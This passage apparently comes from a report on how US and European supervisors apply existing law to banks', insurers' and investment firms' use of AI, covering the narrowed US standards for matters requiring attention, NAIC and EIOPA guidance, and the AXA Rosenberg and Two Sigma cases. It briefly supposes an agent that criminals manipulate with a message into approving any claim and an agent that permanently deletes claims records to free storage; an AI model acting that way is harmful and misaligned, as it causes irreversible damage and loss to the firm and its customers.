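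The test for an MRA is easier to meet. The practice must again be imprudent, but it need only be one that "could reasonably be expected to" cause the same kinds of harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. Examiners can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking law, even without financial harm. The agencies illustrated the difference with Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. In their view, examiners in 2022 could have treated a steep rise in interest rates as reasonably foreseeable and issued an MRA over a bank's vulnerability to it without first showing that harm was likely.

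The agencies refused to put numbers on these tests. Some commenters wanted "likely" to mean a probability of at least 51 percent, and others wanted a fixed fall in capital to count as material. The agencies replied that nobody can measure the probability of future events so precisely, and that a required figure would give "a false sense of precision". Examiners must rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning" and explain their conclusions to the bank. This leaves much room for disagreement, and a bank can now appeal on the ground that its examiner applied the wrong test.

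The threshold for material harm also depends on the bank, and falls as the risks from its size, complexity and activities increase. Examiners can look at separate business lines, but the agencies do not expect them to look at narrow products that are immaterial to the bank as a whole.

The passage on best practices may be the most important for AI guidelines. The agencies agreed with commenters that prudent operation does not require a bank to adopt what its supervisors consider best practices, including any they identify by comparing it with its peers. Singapore's MAS had taken almost the opposite approach, publishing major banks' good practices before it proposed guidelines. A US examiner can still recommend that a bank copy a competitor's AI inventory, but the lack of one does not show that the bank is imprudent. Common practice is not a complete defence either, because the agencies can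 still find that something most banks do is imprudent.

The OCC's announcement, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), acknowledges that the new standard "narrows the scope of practices" that can support an MRA.

### The Federal Reserve's separate standard

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule. It had already given its examiners new instructions in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), a memo of 21 April 2026 from Randall Guynn, its director of supervision, and Julie Williams, his acting deputy. Under the memo, an MRA over safety and soundness requires a "significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition, or significant harm that has already happened. Enforcement action over an unsafe or unsound practice requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", or actual abnormal harm,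 where abnormal means substantially higher than normal or significant.

| Standard | Probability of harm | Seriousness of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Horne (1966), unsafe or unsound practice | Possible | Abnormal risk, loss or damage |
| OCC and FDIC, unsafe or unsound practice | Likely | Material harm to finances, or material risk to the insurance fund |
| OCC and FDIC, MRA | Reasonably to be expected in foreseeable conditions | Material harm to finances, or material risk to the insurance fund |
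| Federal Reserve, enforcement action | Abnormal | Abnormal harm to finances |
| Federal Reserve, MRA | Significant | Significant harm to finances |

The Federal Reserve borrowed Horne's word "abnormal" but applied it to the probability of harm as well as the harm itself, which makes its enforcement test much stricter than his. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also calls the standard "substantially higher" in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) and concludes that the principles on balance favour the banks.

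Guynn and Williams give two examples of clearly significant losses. One would leave the bank below the "well capitalized" level, and the other would quickly drain a large amount of its cash. Smaller losses might also qualify, but an AI tool would have to fail very badly to cause a loss as serious as either example.

Unlike the OCC and FDIC, the Federal Reserve expects its staff to estimate probability and severity, with enough evidence to make the estimate plausible. That evidence could be hard to get for AI. A bank that has not tested its agent has no error rates to show an examiner, so the examiner has less evidence for criticising the lack of testing, even though that is the weakness that most deserves criticism.

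A bank can also avoid an MRA if it finds and reports a weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair. Examiners will then presumptively treat the matter as a nonbinding observation, which gives banks a good reason to look for faults in their AI. Examiners should normally rely on the bank's internal audit to confirm that a repair is complete, and should no longer wait to see whether it lasts.

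A staff memo is easier to change than a regulation, and the vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, can grant exceptions to the new standards. She told Congress that the Federal Reserve was considering a rule of its own, according to PYMNTS's *Capitol Hill Examines Rulemaking as Nonbanks Gain Ground*.

### What examiners can still use

Violations of law are the clearest ground left for an MRA. If an AI payment-screening system lets through transactions that sanctions law prohibits, examiners do not have to show that the bank's finances will suffer. When a bank breaks the law, the OCC and FDIC intend to issue an MRA only if the violation is substantive. Substantive violations include those that are systemic, involve insider misconduct or have more than a minimal effect on customers. The agencies can order a bank to correct lesser violations without an MRA.

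The OCC and FDIC will not issue MRAs over violations of federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because Congress made the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau responsible for supervising those banks' compliance with that law. An OCC examiner who finds that a large bank's lending model discriminates in violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act must therefore leave the matter to the bureau.

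The safety and soundness standards behind the correction plans described earlier also remain in force, at 12 CFR part 30 for the OCC and part 364 for the FDIC. The two agencies decided that failing to meet these guidelines is not a violation of law, so they cannot issue an MRA on that ground. But they also describe the standards as distinct from a finding of an unsafe or unsound practice, so an agency can apparently still demand a correction plan over weak internal controls without showing that material financial harm is likely.

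Part 30 also shows how an informal expectation can become a formal standard. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the OCC began informally telling large banks about its "heightened expectations" for their governance. In 2014 it turned these into guidelines, in an appendix to part 30, that set minimum standards for risk governance. Nothing in the new rule prevents the OCC from doing the same for AI, though its current leadership has shown no sign of wanting to.

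For weaknesses too small for an MRA, examiners can make supervisory observations, which a bank may ignore. Examiners cannot demand an action plan or check whether the bank has made the suggested change. They can turn an observation into an MRA only if something about the bank or its circumstances changes, and not just because the bank has declined it several times. The agencies can still use the facts behind an observation to support the bank's rating, which may suffer as a result.

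That route may also narrow. In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the agencies coordinate their examinations, proposed to focus CAMELS ratings on material financial risk. In *Supervision and regulation*, her testimony to Congress that June, Bowman (2026) described the plan as replacing "subjective management assessments with measurable factors". If the council adopts the proposal, untested AI may have little effect on a rating until it starts to cost the bank money.

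The federal definitions cover only what the OCC and FDIC do, so state banking departments can still criticise a state-chartered bank's AI controls under state law. State examiners have had an AI playbook since September 2026. Federal agencies also depend on state examiners' work. The Federal Reserve, for example, alternates examinations with the state at some of its member banks and relies on the state's conclusions where it can. But states do not examine national banks, which include several of the country's largest.

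### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

Two days after the rule took effect, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. It announced the framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the Trump administration's name for all AI, including ordinary chatbots. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic AI, so it covers much of what SR 26-2 left out.

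Its sixteen components include permitted uses, human control, testing, suppliers and internal audit. The central idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure increase. The OCC bases risk on what a system can do. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. ASIFMA's members had made a similar argument to MAS when they objected to using complexity as a main measure of risk.

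The OCC presents the framework as having very little force. It addresses the text to examiners, who "may" use it, and calls the considerations in it illustrative. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk. The OCC calls the framework, which it says it prepared with help from AI, a "living document" and expects to update it regularly.

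Banks will probably still read the framework closely, because it is the best available guide to what an OCC examiner will ask. SR 11-7 gained much of its influence this way, but examiners now have much less power to act on a bad answer. The framework is also in slight tension with the new rule. In a footnote, the OCC commits to giving banks "a model of best practices" for AI, although prudent operation does not require banks to follow best practices.

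### An agent that loses $3 million a year

Suppose the bank with the refund agent is a national bank that earns $2 billion a year. Nobody tested the agent before it went live, and it pays some customers refunds they are not owed. The bank expects to lose $3 million a year from these refunds, or 0.15 percent of its earnings.

In 2022 an OCC examiner could have issued an MRA over the missing tests. The examiner would have described the weakness as poor control over a system that moves money, and could have cited SR 11-7 for examples of proper testing. The board would have had to see the MRA, and the OCC would have expected the bank to test the agent, perhaps restrict its authority in the meantime, and show that the fix worked. A public order would have been unlikely even then, because a loss of this size is hard to describe as abnormal under the Horne standard.

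Since November 2026 the examiner has had to satisfy both parts of the MRA test. Letting an untested agent pay out money is probably imprudent, even though banks need not follow best practices. But $3 million is probably too little to be material, even with the lower threshold for a large bank and the option of looking at the card business separately. The examiner can still make an observation, which the bank may ignore. The new framework would help the examiner explain why an agent with access to money deserves more testing, but it would not help show that the financial harm is material.

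The examiner could look for a violation of law instead. If the agent also wrongly refused refunds, the bank might be in breach of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which protects customers who report errors. But a bank that earns $2 billion almost certainly has more than $10 billion in assets, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would handle that violation. The OCC could still demand a correction plan under part 30, but that would be a heavy response to a $3 million problem, and the OCC's stated policy is to use the least intervention reasonably necessary.

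Two agents can also have the same expected loss but very different worst cases. One might pay out $3 million a year in mistaken refunds, while the other has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $300 million, perhaps because criminals discover a message that makes it approve any claim. The $300 million loss would equal about 55 days of the bank's earnings and could well be material. But a 1 percent chance is hard to call "likely", and an examiner could issue an MRA only by showing that such an attack was reasonably foreseeable and not merely speculative. Test results would help establish whether it was, but this bank has none.

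At a small bank that earns $12 million a year, the same $3 million loss would take a quarter of its earnings. An examiner could probably issue an MRA there, even though the threshold for material harm is higher at small, simple banks. One commenter similarly objected that the rule would fall disproportionately on smaller institutions and rarely apply to larger ones. The agencies responded by lowering the threshold as a bank's risks increase, but a modest adjustment would not make a loss of 0.15 percent of earnings material.

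### Whether controls fail before finances

The agencies argue that examiners spent too much time on paperwork. Bowman says the Federal Reserve reviewed all its outstanding MRAs and found that many concerned procedures or documentation, while others held very different firms to the best practices of the largest banks. She believes this distracted banks and examiners from serious risks and discouraged innovation. The FDIC also wanted to shift its attention "away from risk management process" and towards core financial risks. The bank failures of 2023 support part of this argument, since the OCC and FDIC attribute them to material weaknesses in the banks' finances.

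Cost was another reason. The OCC expects the fall in MRAs to save banks more than $100 million a year, partly because they will need fewer consultants, some of whom charge $1,200 an hour.

Several critics argued in their comments that weak policies and procedures usually appear before losses do, so examiners who wait until material harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it. Others feared that the rule would leave examiners unable to deal with unlikely but very damaging events, or would encourage banks to neglect controls to increase profits.

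The agencies replied that the critics had not shown a link between weak procedures and later losses, and that the claim did not match their own supervisory experience. They published no data on that experience, and their own example partly supports the critics. They accept that unsupported operating systems and poor security updates may justify action before an attack causes the bank any loss, because criminals commonly exploit such weaknesses. They also concede that a narrower MRA standard could delay the discovery of risks, though they consider this unlikely.

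The required link is particularly hard to demonstrate for AI agents. Security specialists have decades of evidence on what happens to banks that neglect software updates, but banks haven't used agents long enough to produce a comparable record. An examiner can point to an agent's errors in testing, if the bank has tested it, but rarely to a history of similar agents causing material losses. A strict reading of the rule would therefore give banks the most protection on the risks that supervisors know least about. The wording also seems to allow a looser reading, under which examiners could treat an agent with broad access to payments much like an unpatched operating system.

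One commenter asked the agencies to invite public comment on the rule after about 36 months, so that they could judge whether it needed changes. The agencies said they could not commit to that.

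## Insurance: unfair-practice laws and governance duties applied to AI

A US insurance examiner can act on a faulty AI system without showing that it threatens the insurer's finances. A model that wrongly refuses claims usually raises profits, at least for a while, so the financial tests that federal bank examiners now apply would rarely catch it. Insurance laws have long covered how insurers set prices and pay claims, and state supervisors have based their AI guidance mainly on those laws. The European Union's guidance for insurers relies more on governance duties.

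### The model bulletin of 2023

In the United States, states supervise insurers, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC writes model laws and guidance, which take effect only where a state adopts them. In December 2023 it adopted a model bulletin on AI, with blanks for each state's insurance department to fill in its name and statutes. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the bulletin by early 2026.

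NAIC (2023) reminds insurers that their decisions must comply with insurance law, whatever tools they use to make them. The bulletin relies on five model laws, which states enact in their own versions.

| Model law | What it does | How the bulletin applies it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Trade Practices Act | Defines and prohibits unfair or deceptive practices | The prohibition holds whatever method the insurer used |
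| Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act | Sets standards for investigating and settling claims | A model's refusals have to meet the same standards as an employee's |
| Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure Act | Makes insurers report on how they govern themselves | The report covers the governance of AI that affects consumers |
| Property and Casualty Model Rating Law | Prohibits excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory rates | The insurer answers for rates that a model helped to set |
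| Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law | Sets out how departments investigate insurers' market practices | Departments can investigate an insurer's AI in the same way |

None of these laws mentions an AI programme. The NAIC justifies one by arguing that AI without proper controls raises the risk of inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory decisions, so insurers should have controls designed for it. This is sensible advice, but a duty to avoid a bad result does not strictly imply a duty to keep particular paperwork. A small insurer with one well-understood model and no written programme may treat its customers well. The NAIC accepts this, since it allows insurers to show compliance by other means and denies that it wants to "prescribe specific practices".

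The bulletin's definitions also keep it close to existing law. An "adverse consumer outcome", which the programme should prevent, means only a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates standards the department already enforces. But the NAIC reads those standards quite strictly in one place, where it says they require, at a minimum, that decisions are not "inaccurate". The model claims law is narrower. It generally covers an improper practice only if the insurer commits it flagrantly or often enough to indicate a general business practice, so an insurer that made one honest mistake could fairly object that the bulletin overstates its duty.

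ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text* (2023) reported that trade groups objected to the word "bias" because it was not the legal standard their industry used. The legal test is unfair discrimination, and insurers routinely discriminate lawfully by charging more for higher risks. The NAIC kept the word but used it for something insurers should analyse and minimise in their data, so bias is not automatically a violation.

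### What an examiner can ask for

The NAIC expects each insurer to have a written programme for AI that makes or supports regulated decisions. Senior managers should be responsible for the programme and accountable to the board. The programme should cover each system from design to retirement, including systems from outside vendors, and include an inventory of predictive models. It should also provide for telling affected consumers that the insurer uses AI. Controls should be stricter where a system could do consumers more harm. An insurer may build the programme on a voluntary framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

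In an investigation, the department may request the programme, evidence that the insurer follows it, and details of any AI systems the programme doesn't cover. For a particular model, it may ask where the data came from, how the insurer tested the model, and whether its performance has declined since launch. If a vendor supplied the model, the department may also ask for the contract, the insurer's checks on the vendor before the purchase, and any later audits. The NAIC suggests contract terms that give insurers audit rights and oblige vendors to cooperate with regulators, but only "where appropriate and available", so insurers may still be able to use a vendor that refuses these terms.

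Examiners also put these questions to insurers without a programme, and the NAIC advises insurers to design their documentation with examiners' requests in mind. These requests probably have more effect than the disclaimers about alternative practices, because an insurer that has kept an inventory of its AI systems can send it within a day, while one that hasn't must reconstruct years of decisions during an investigation.

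### The 2026 pilot

In the summer of 2025, an NAIC working group proposed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a common questionnaire for examiners. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, explained that states did not have to use it (InsuranceNewsNet, *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*), but the industry still resisted. The group planned to take comments on each part and edit the text on screen at an extended session that December (NAIC, 2025). Trade groups were still critical shortly before the pilot began (InsuranceNewsNet, *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*).

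The pilot started in March 2026 in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. These states generally approached insurers based in their own state, according to the law firm Bressler in *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026). Some added the questions to examinations they had already planned, and others sent them separately. By August the working group had renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

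Version 5.0, which NAIC (2026) published at the end of August, has four parts:

- The first counts an insurer's AI systems in each area of its business, from marketing to reinsurance, and separates models that directly affect consumers from those that could materially affect its finances.
- The second covers the AI programme. It asks, for example, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, whether it tracks complaints about AI, and whether it cut staff when it introduced a system.
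- The third concerns individual high-risk models, including their limitations and the date of their last test.
- The fourth lists 24 types of data that a model might use, among them aerial images, voice analysis, social media and criminal convictions.

The instructions say that the questions about AI programmes are not meant to create new requirements. But one question is whether the company has adopted a written programme, and few compliance officers would want to answer "no" in an examination. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) describes AI governance as moving "from the policy manual into the examination file". Lawyers differ on how worried insurers should be. In Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*, Scott Kosnoff of Faegre Drinker said regulators mostly wanted to "get smart about how insurers are using AI". Foley & Lardner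 warns in Mondaq's *What To Do If You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* that a request is also "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that may influence what examiners look at later. Both can be true, because an examiner who learns that an insurer has many untested models will probably consider that in later examinations.

The results the NAIC had published by August were mostly about the questionnaire and showed little about how well insurers control their AI. After feedback from the pilot, NAIC staff clarified the difference between an AI system and an AI model and explained how a company should decide what is material. They also made clear that examiners can stop after the first part if an insurer uses little AI. But they expanded the questionnaire too, adding an explicit request for an inventory of models and new questions on explainability and the oversight of vendors' models.

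Defining AI was also a problem in the pilot. Insurers have long set prices with generalized linear models, which estimate how factors such as a driver's age relate to the chance of an accident. The supplement classes these models as machine learning but counts them separately so that examiners can decide whether to look into them further. Leaving them out would have saved insurers much work, but older models can also discriminate unfairly.

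Insurers may describe their controls well in a questionnaire even if the controls are weak. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that two companies could have the same policy and very different governance in practice. He considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never led to any change, and wanted companies to give an example of a person challenging or stopping a model's decision. Insurers most often told him that they kept a human in the loop, but they mostly said this in conversation, and he had seen little documentation. Version 5.0 partly addresses this with a request for the document and page that describe each control. An examiner could then confirm that a procedure exists, but not that anyone follows it.

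The working group aimed to adopt a final version at the NAIC's national meeting in November 2026, after two rounds of public comment.

### New York's letter and Colorado's rules

Some large states have written their own guidance. In July 2024 New York's Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter on insurers' use of AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing. The letter relies on existing law, particularly the state's bans on unfair discrimination, and creates no separate offence.

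The letter gives more detail than the NAIC's bulletin on how to test for discrimination. An insurer should first check whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference. If there is one, the insurer should still search for a less discriminatory method that would meet the same business need. The department's suggested measures include the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's. If an insurer accepts 60 percent of applicants from one group and 80 percent from another, the ratio is 0.75. The department also expects an insurer to give specific reasons for an adverse decision, even if a vendor regards its algorithm as a trade secret.

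Colorado started with a 2021 statute that prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. The law also required the insurance commissioner to write rules. The resulting governance regulation has bound life insurers since November 2023, and the state extended it to insurers of private cars and health plans in October 2025. These insurers must maintain a governance framework, document their tests for unfair discrimination and report to the state on fixed dates, and an officer must attest to compliance. A breach can lead to a fine, an order to stop or the loss of a licence.

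New York's guideline therefore describes the testing more fully than Colorado's regulation, but has no deadline, attestation or penalty. A New York insurer does not break a rule merely by never testing its pricing model. The department would have to find unfair discrimination or the breach of some other duty, which is harder without test results. A Colorado insurer breaks the regulation the day it misses its filing date, even if its model is fair. The filing requirement also gives the state the information without an examination. However, Colorado's law is narrower in scope, because it does not cover a model that uses only the insurer's own data, whereas New York's letter covers AI systems in underwriting and pricing more generally.

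Other states are still deciding how far to go. California is surveying insurers on their use of AI and will hold a public workshop on 15 December 2026 to help it decide whether it needs more safeguards or guidance (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). It has already made it binding for insurers to assess how AI, among other risks, could affect their finances, under solvency requirements it completed this autumn (Insurance Journal, *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers*, 2026). Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and wants insurers to be able to halt unauthorised actions by AI (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026).

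The interest in stopping a system reflects a risk that consumer laws handle badly. At the August meeting, Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov contrasted a chatbot that misinforms a customer, an error staff can correct, with an agent that permanently deletes an insurer's claims records to free up storage. The chatbot's error could well be an unfair practice, but the deletion might ruin the company, and governance and solvency duties fit that risk much better.

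### The European opinion of August 2025

The European approach rests mainly on governance duties. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) coordinates the national authorities that supervise insurers in the European Union, but does not license or routinely examine insurers itself. On 6 August 2025, it published an opinion on AI governance and risk management addressed to those authorities. The opinion affects insurers only through them.

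EIOPA presents the opinion as an explanation of existing law, mainly Solvency II, the directive that sets capital and governance requirements for insurers. Solvency II requires an effective system of governance, including risk management and internal control. EIOPA applies this requirement to AI by describing suitable data management, records, testing, human oversight and explanations. The Insurance Distribution Directive, which governs how firms design and sell insurance, requires firms to act honestly, fairly and professionally in customers' best interests when they distribute insurance, and to keep their products under review. EIOPA draws on these duties when it asks insurers to prevent unfair results and give customers a way to seek redress.

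An insurer should first assess how much harm each system could do, considering, for example, how many people it affects, how sensitive the data is and how far the system acts on its own. It can then choose controls in proportion to that potential harm. The NAIC's bulletin works in much the same way.

The opinion does not cover AI systems that the EU's AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk. In insurance, the high-risk class is mainly AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The opinion covers most other AI at insurers, including models that price car insurance or handle claims.

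EIOPA expects national supervisors to use the opinion, in proportion to the risk, when they assess insurers. The opinion does not bind them, but EIOPA plans to review their practices in August 2027, two years after publication. A supervisor that has done nothing by then will have to explain itself to EIOPA and the other supervisors, which gives the opinion some force. However, an insurer in a country with a small or reluctant supervisor may notice little change before the review.

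### A model that refuses valid claims

Suppose a home insurer uses a vendor's model to approve or refuse claims for water damage. Its policies cover burst pipes but not slow leaks. The model processes 40,000 claims a year and refuses 4,000 of them. After the vendor updates it, the model starts to misclassify some burst pipes as slow leaks. An employee reopens a random sample of 400 refusals and finds that the insurer should have paid 60, or 15 percent. This suggests about 600 wrongful refusals a year, with a sampling error range of roughly 460 to 740. At an average of $8,000 a claim, the insurer is keeping about $4.8 million a year that it owes its customers.

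Without the sample, the insurer might not notice. If only 200 of the refused customers appeal and 80 win, it records 80 errors, and the appeals process may appear to be working.

In a US state that has adopted the bulletin, complaints might lead the department to investigate. The examiner would ask for the test results and find that nobody retested the model after the update. But the legal case would rest on the state's claims law. The NAIC's template for that law prohibits insurers from refusing claims without a reasonable investigation, if they do so flagrantly or often enough to indicate a general business practice. An employee's scattered mistakes might not meet that standard, but a model tends to repeat the same mistake on similar facts, so 600 refusals look much more like a practice. The insurer could say that it did not know, but the frequency standard does not depend on knowledge.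 Prompt repayment would probably reduce any penalty.

The missing retest makes it harder for the insurer to argue that its investigations were reasonable, but it is not itself the violation. An insurer with excellent controls could still break the claims law if its model refused enough valid claims. The department would have little to charge an insurer with if its model made no errors, even if it had no controls. New York's letter would not apply here because it concerns underwriting and pricing. Colorado's statute covers claims, but only if the model uses outside consumer data and the refusals fall unfairly on a protected group.

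A European supervisor could act earlier. Solvency II makes an insurer fully responsible for work it outsources, and failing to retest a vendor's model can be a weakness in internal control even if no one has yet counted the refusals. The supervisor could ask how the insurer rated the model's risk, who could overrule the model and what records the insurer kept, and then require improvements. It could also raise the insurer's capital requirement, but only if governance fell significantly short of Solvency II's standards and other measures were unlikely to fix this in time, so one bad update would not normally justify an increase.

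The EU's Insurance Distribution Directive excludes the professional management of claims from its definition of distribution, so its general duty of fairness may not directly cover the refusals. A supervisor could instead use insurers' duty to review their products, since a policy that often fails to pay for burst pipes is not giving customers the cover the insurer designed it to provide. National laws on claims and contracts may be simpler to use.

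Under either system, someone still has to find the roughly 520 customers with valid claims who did not win an appeal. A complaints process would miss most of them because they never complained. The insurer would have to reopen old refusals. If the supervisor only asked it to fix the model, those customers would remain unpaid.

A government can also set terms as a customer. In September 2026, Connecticut announced rules on AI for health insurers that serve its state employee plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). An insurer that wants the state's business has a reason to comply whether or not an examiner would find a violation.

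### Why enforcement orders are a poor measure

The bulletin creates no offence, so a department that penalised the home insurer would accuse it of breaking the claims law, and the order would not need to mention the bulletin. Somebody who searched public orders for AI guidelines would miss the case, even if the bulletin had influenced every question the examiner asked.

Many cases also end without a public order. The NAIC's supplement includes a question on whether regulators have ever acted against an insurer over a high-risk model, and it lists informal agreements and voluntary compliance plans, as well as fines, as examples of such action. The answers are confidential to the extent each state's law allows. Outsiders therefore might not be able to tell an insurer that rebuilt its claims model after a difficult meeting with an examiner from one whose examiner never asked about AI.

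If a search found no order that cited an AI guideline, we could reasonably conclude that supervisors do not routinely punish departures from guidelines publicly and cite the guideline when they do. We still would not know whether insurers follow the guidelines. Anonymous results from the pilot could show much more, such as how many insurers retested their models after a vendor's update and how many refused claims they reopened as a result.

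## Investment firms: compliance programmes and general licence duties

Supervision of investment firms leaves more of a public record, because serious cases usually end in a published order or judgment. Four such cases, two from the United States and two from Australia, concern faulty investment models or poor computer security. In each, a supervisor applied a broad duty to technology that no specific rule covered, and had to establish that the firm's controls were inadequate. Much of the evidence came from the firms, including warnings from staff and written policies they had not followed. None of the cases involved generative AI or an AI guideline.

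### Duties of advisers, brokers and licensees

A US investment adviser manages clients' money or advises them for a fee. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, it has a fiduciary duty to act in their best interests and disclose all material facts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the larger advisers. Rule 206(4)-7, the compliance rule it adopted in 2003, requires a registered adviser to have written policies and procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent violations of the Act, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer.

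The compliance rule applies to advisers' models even though it does not mention them. An adviser that tells clients its model limits their risk may mislead them if the model does not, so the adviser needs procedures to check. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that inadequate procedures would be a violation "independent of any other securities law violation", so the SEC can legally act before a client loses money.

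The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates US brokers under the SEC's oversight. Its Rule 3110 requires brokers to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's own rules. FINRA applied this rule to generative AI in Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024. For example, if a broker uses a language model to search its employees' emails for misconduct, the broker's procedures should cover the model's accuracy and reliability, the privacy and integrity of the data, and model risk management.

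Like MAS's guidance on money laundering, FINRA's notice created no new requirements, as FINRA stated. If a broker's untested model failed to flag a fraudulent email, FINRA would have to accuse the broker under Rule 3110 of having an unreasonable supervisory system.

In Australia, financial services licensees have general duties under section 912A of the Corporations Act. They must do "all things necessary" to provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", and most must also have adequate resources and risk management systems. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) enforces these duties in court, and since 13 March 2019 it has been able to seek civil penalties for breaches.

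### The rule that the SEC withdrew

The SEC tried to write a specific rule in July 2023, when it proposed to regulate advisers' and brokers' use of predictive data analytics. It feared that an app or algorithm might steer investors towards whatever earned the firm most. A firm would have had to identify such conflicts of interest and eliminate or neutralise their effect. The proposal's definition of the technology covered almost any model or computational method that predicts or guides investment behaviour, and critics complained that it would include ordinary spreadsheets.

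The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others, leaving general duties to cover these conflicts. Under those duties, an adviser whose algorithm favours the firm's own funds must disclose the conflict and obtain clients' informed consent, but can then usually keep using the algorithm. The proposed rule would have required more than disclosure.

SEC examiners still ask about AI. Their priorities for the 2026 fiscal year, published in November 2025, included whether firms had adequate procedures to monitor and supervise their AI in areas such as trading, fraud detection and preventing money laundering. The examiners also planned to check whether automated advice suited the client and whether firms described their AI accurately. The SEC had already fined advisers for inaccurate descriptions. The priorities are the staff's views and have no legal force, but advisers can use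 them to anticipate likely questions. If an adviser's answers are poor, the examiners normally write to it privately, listing the deficiencies and asking how it will correct them.

### AXA Rosenberg's coding error

AXA Rosenberg, a Californian money manager, used a computer model that chose shares for clients largely without human involvement. One part of the model estimated risks and another, the optimiser, balanced them against expected returns. In April 2007, the programmers who connected a new risk component to the optimiser did not properly convert between decimals and percentages. A 4 percent risk written as 0.04 looks a hundred times too small beside figures written as percentages. The optimiser therefore gave far too little weight to common risks, such as holding too many shares in one industry.

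The firm had run simulations before it introduced the new component, but nobody had independently checked the programmers' code. An employee found the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it at once. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) states that a senior official told staff to keep quiet about the error and not to fix it for the time being. The SEC (2011) later charged Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, with giving those instructions. Clients were already complaining about their returns, and the firm blamed market volatility. It told SEC examiners about the error on 31 March 2010, the day they arrived for an inspection, and told its clients two weeks later.

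The error affected 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. The firm repaid that sum and paid a $25 million penalty, and Rosenberg paid a $2.5 million penalty in his settlement. The SEC (2012) described the cases against the firm and Rosenberg as its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model.

Most of the SEC's case concerned the concealment, which would have been unlawful whatever the underlying problem. The charge under the compliance rule went back to 2007, when the firm put the model into use without enough quality control over the code. A firm that had concealed nothing could face the same charge, although the SEC might well have been more lenient with a firm that told its clients promptly.

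The SEC relied on the rule and on its own 2003 explanation of it, under which each adviser should identify the risks in its particular operations and design procedures to address them. It also quoted AXA Rosenberg's internal policy, which required staff to tell top management about any control failure that cost $25,000 or more; the eventual loss was over $200 million. The SEC cited no published standard on how to test code.

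The unit that built the model was a registered adviser, so the SEC could apply the compliance rule to it directly. A developer of general-purpose AI models does not normally need to register as an adviser, so if its model had a similar error, the SEC could apply the rule only to the firms that relied on the model.

### Two Sigma's unrepaired weaknesses

By March 2019, employees at Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, had noticed that staff could change the settings of live investment models without approval, but the firm did not fix this until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, and Two Sigma made investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made.

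In January 2025 two Two Sigma companies agreed to pay a combined penalty of $90 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, as Investment Executive reported. They had already repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that lost money. The SEC found that they had breached their fiduciary duty and the compliance rule and had failed to supervise an employee, Jian Wu. The penalty also covered a violation of whistleblower protection rules, so only part of it was for the model weaknesses. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the agency sued Wu in September 2025 and accused him of manipulating the models to increase his pay.

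The SEC again did not need an outside standard, because Two Sigma's own staff had identified the weakness and the firm had not fixed it for more than four years. Sanjay Wadhwa, then the SEC's acting enforcement director, criticised the firm's years of inaction.

This reasoning would apply easily to AI. If an adviser's engineers warn that outsiders can manipulate its trading agent, the SEC can use their warning as evidence that the adviser knew what its procedures had to prevent. Firms that never look for weaknesses gain only limited protection from their ignorance, because the compliance charge against AXA Rosenberg was based partly on checks that the company had not made.

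### Two hacking cases in Australia

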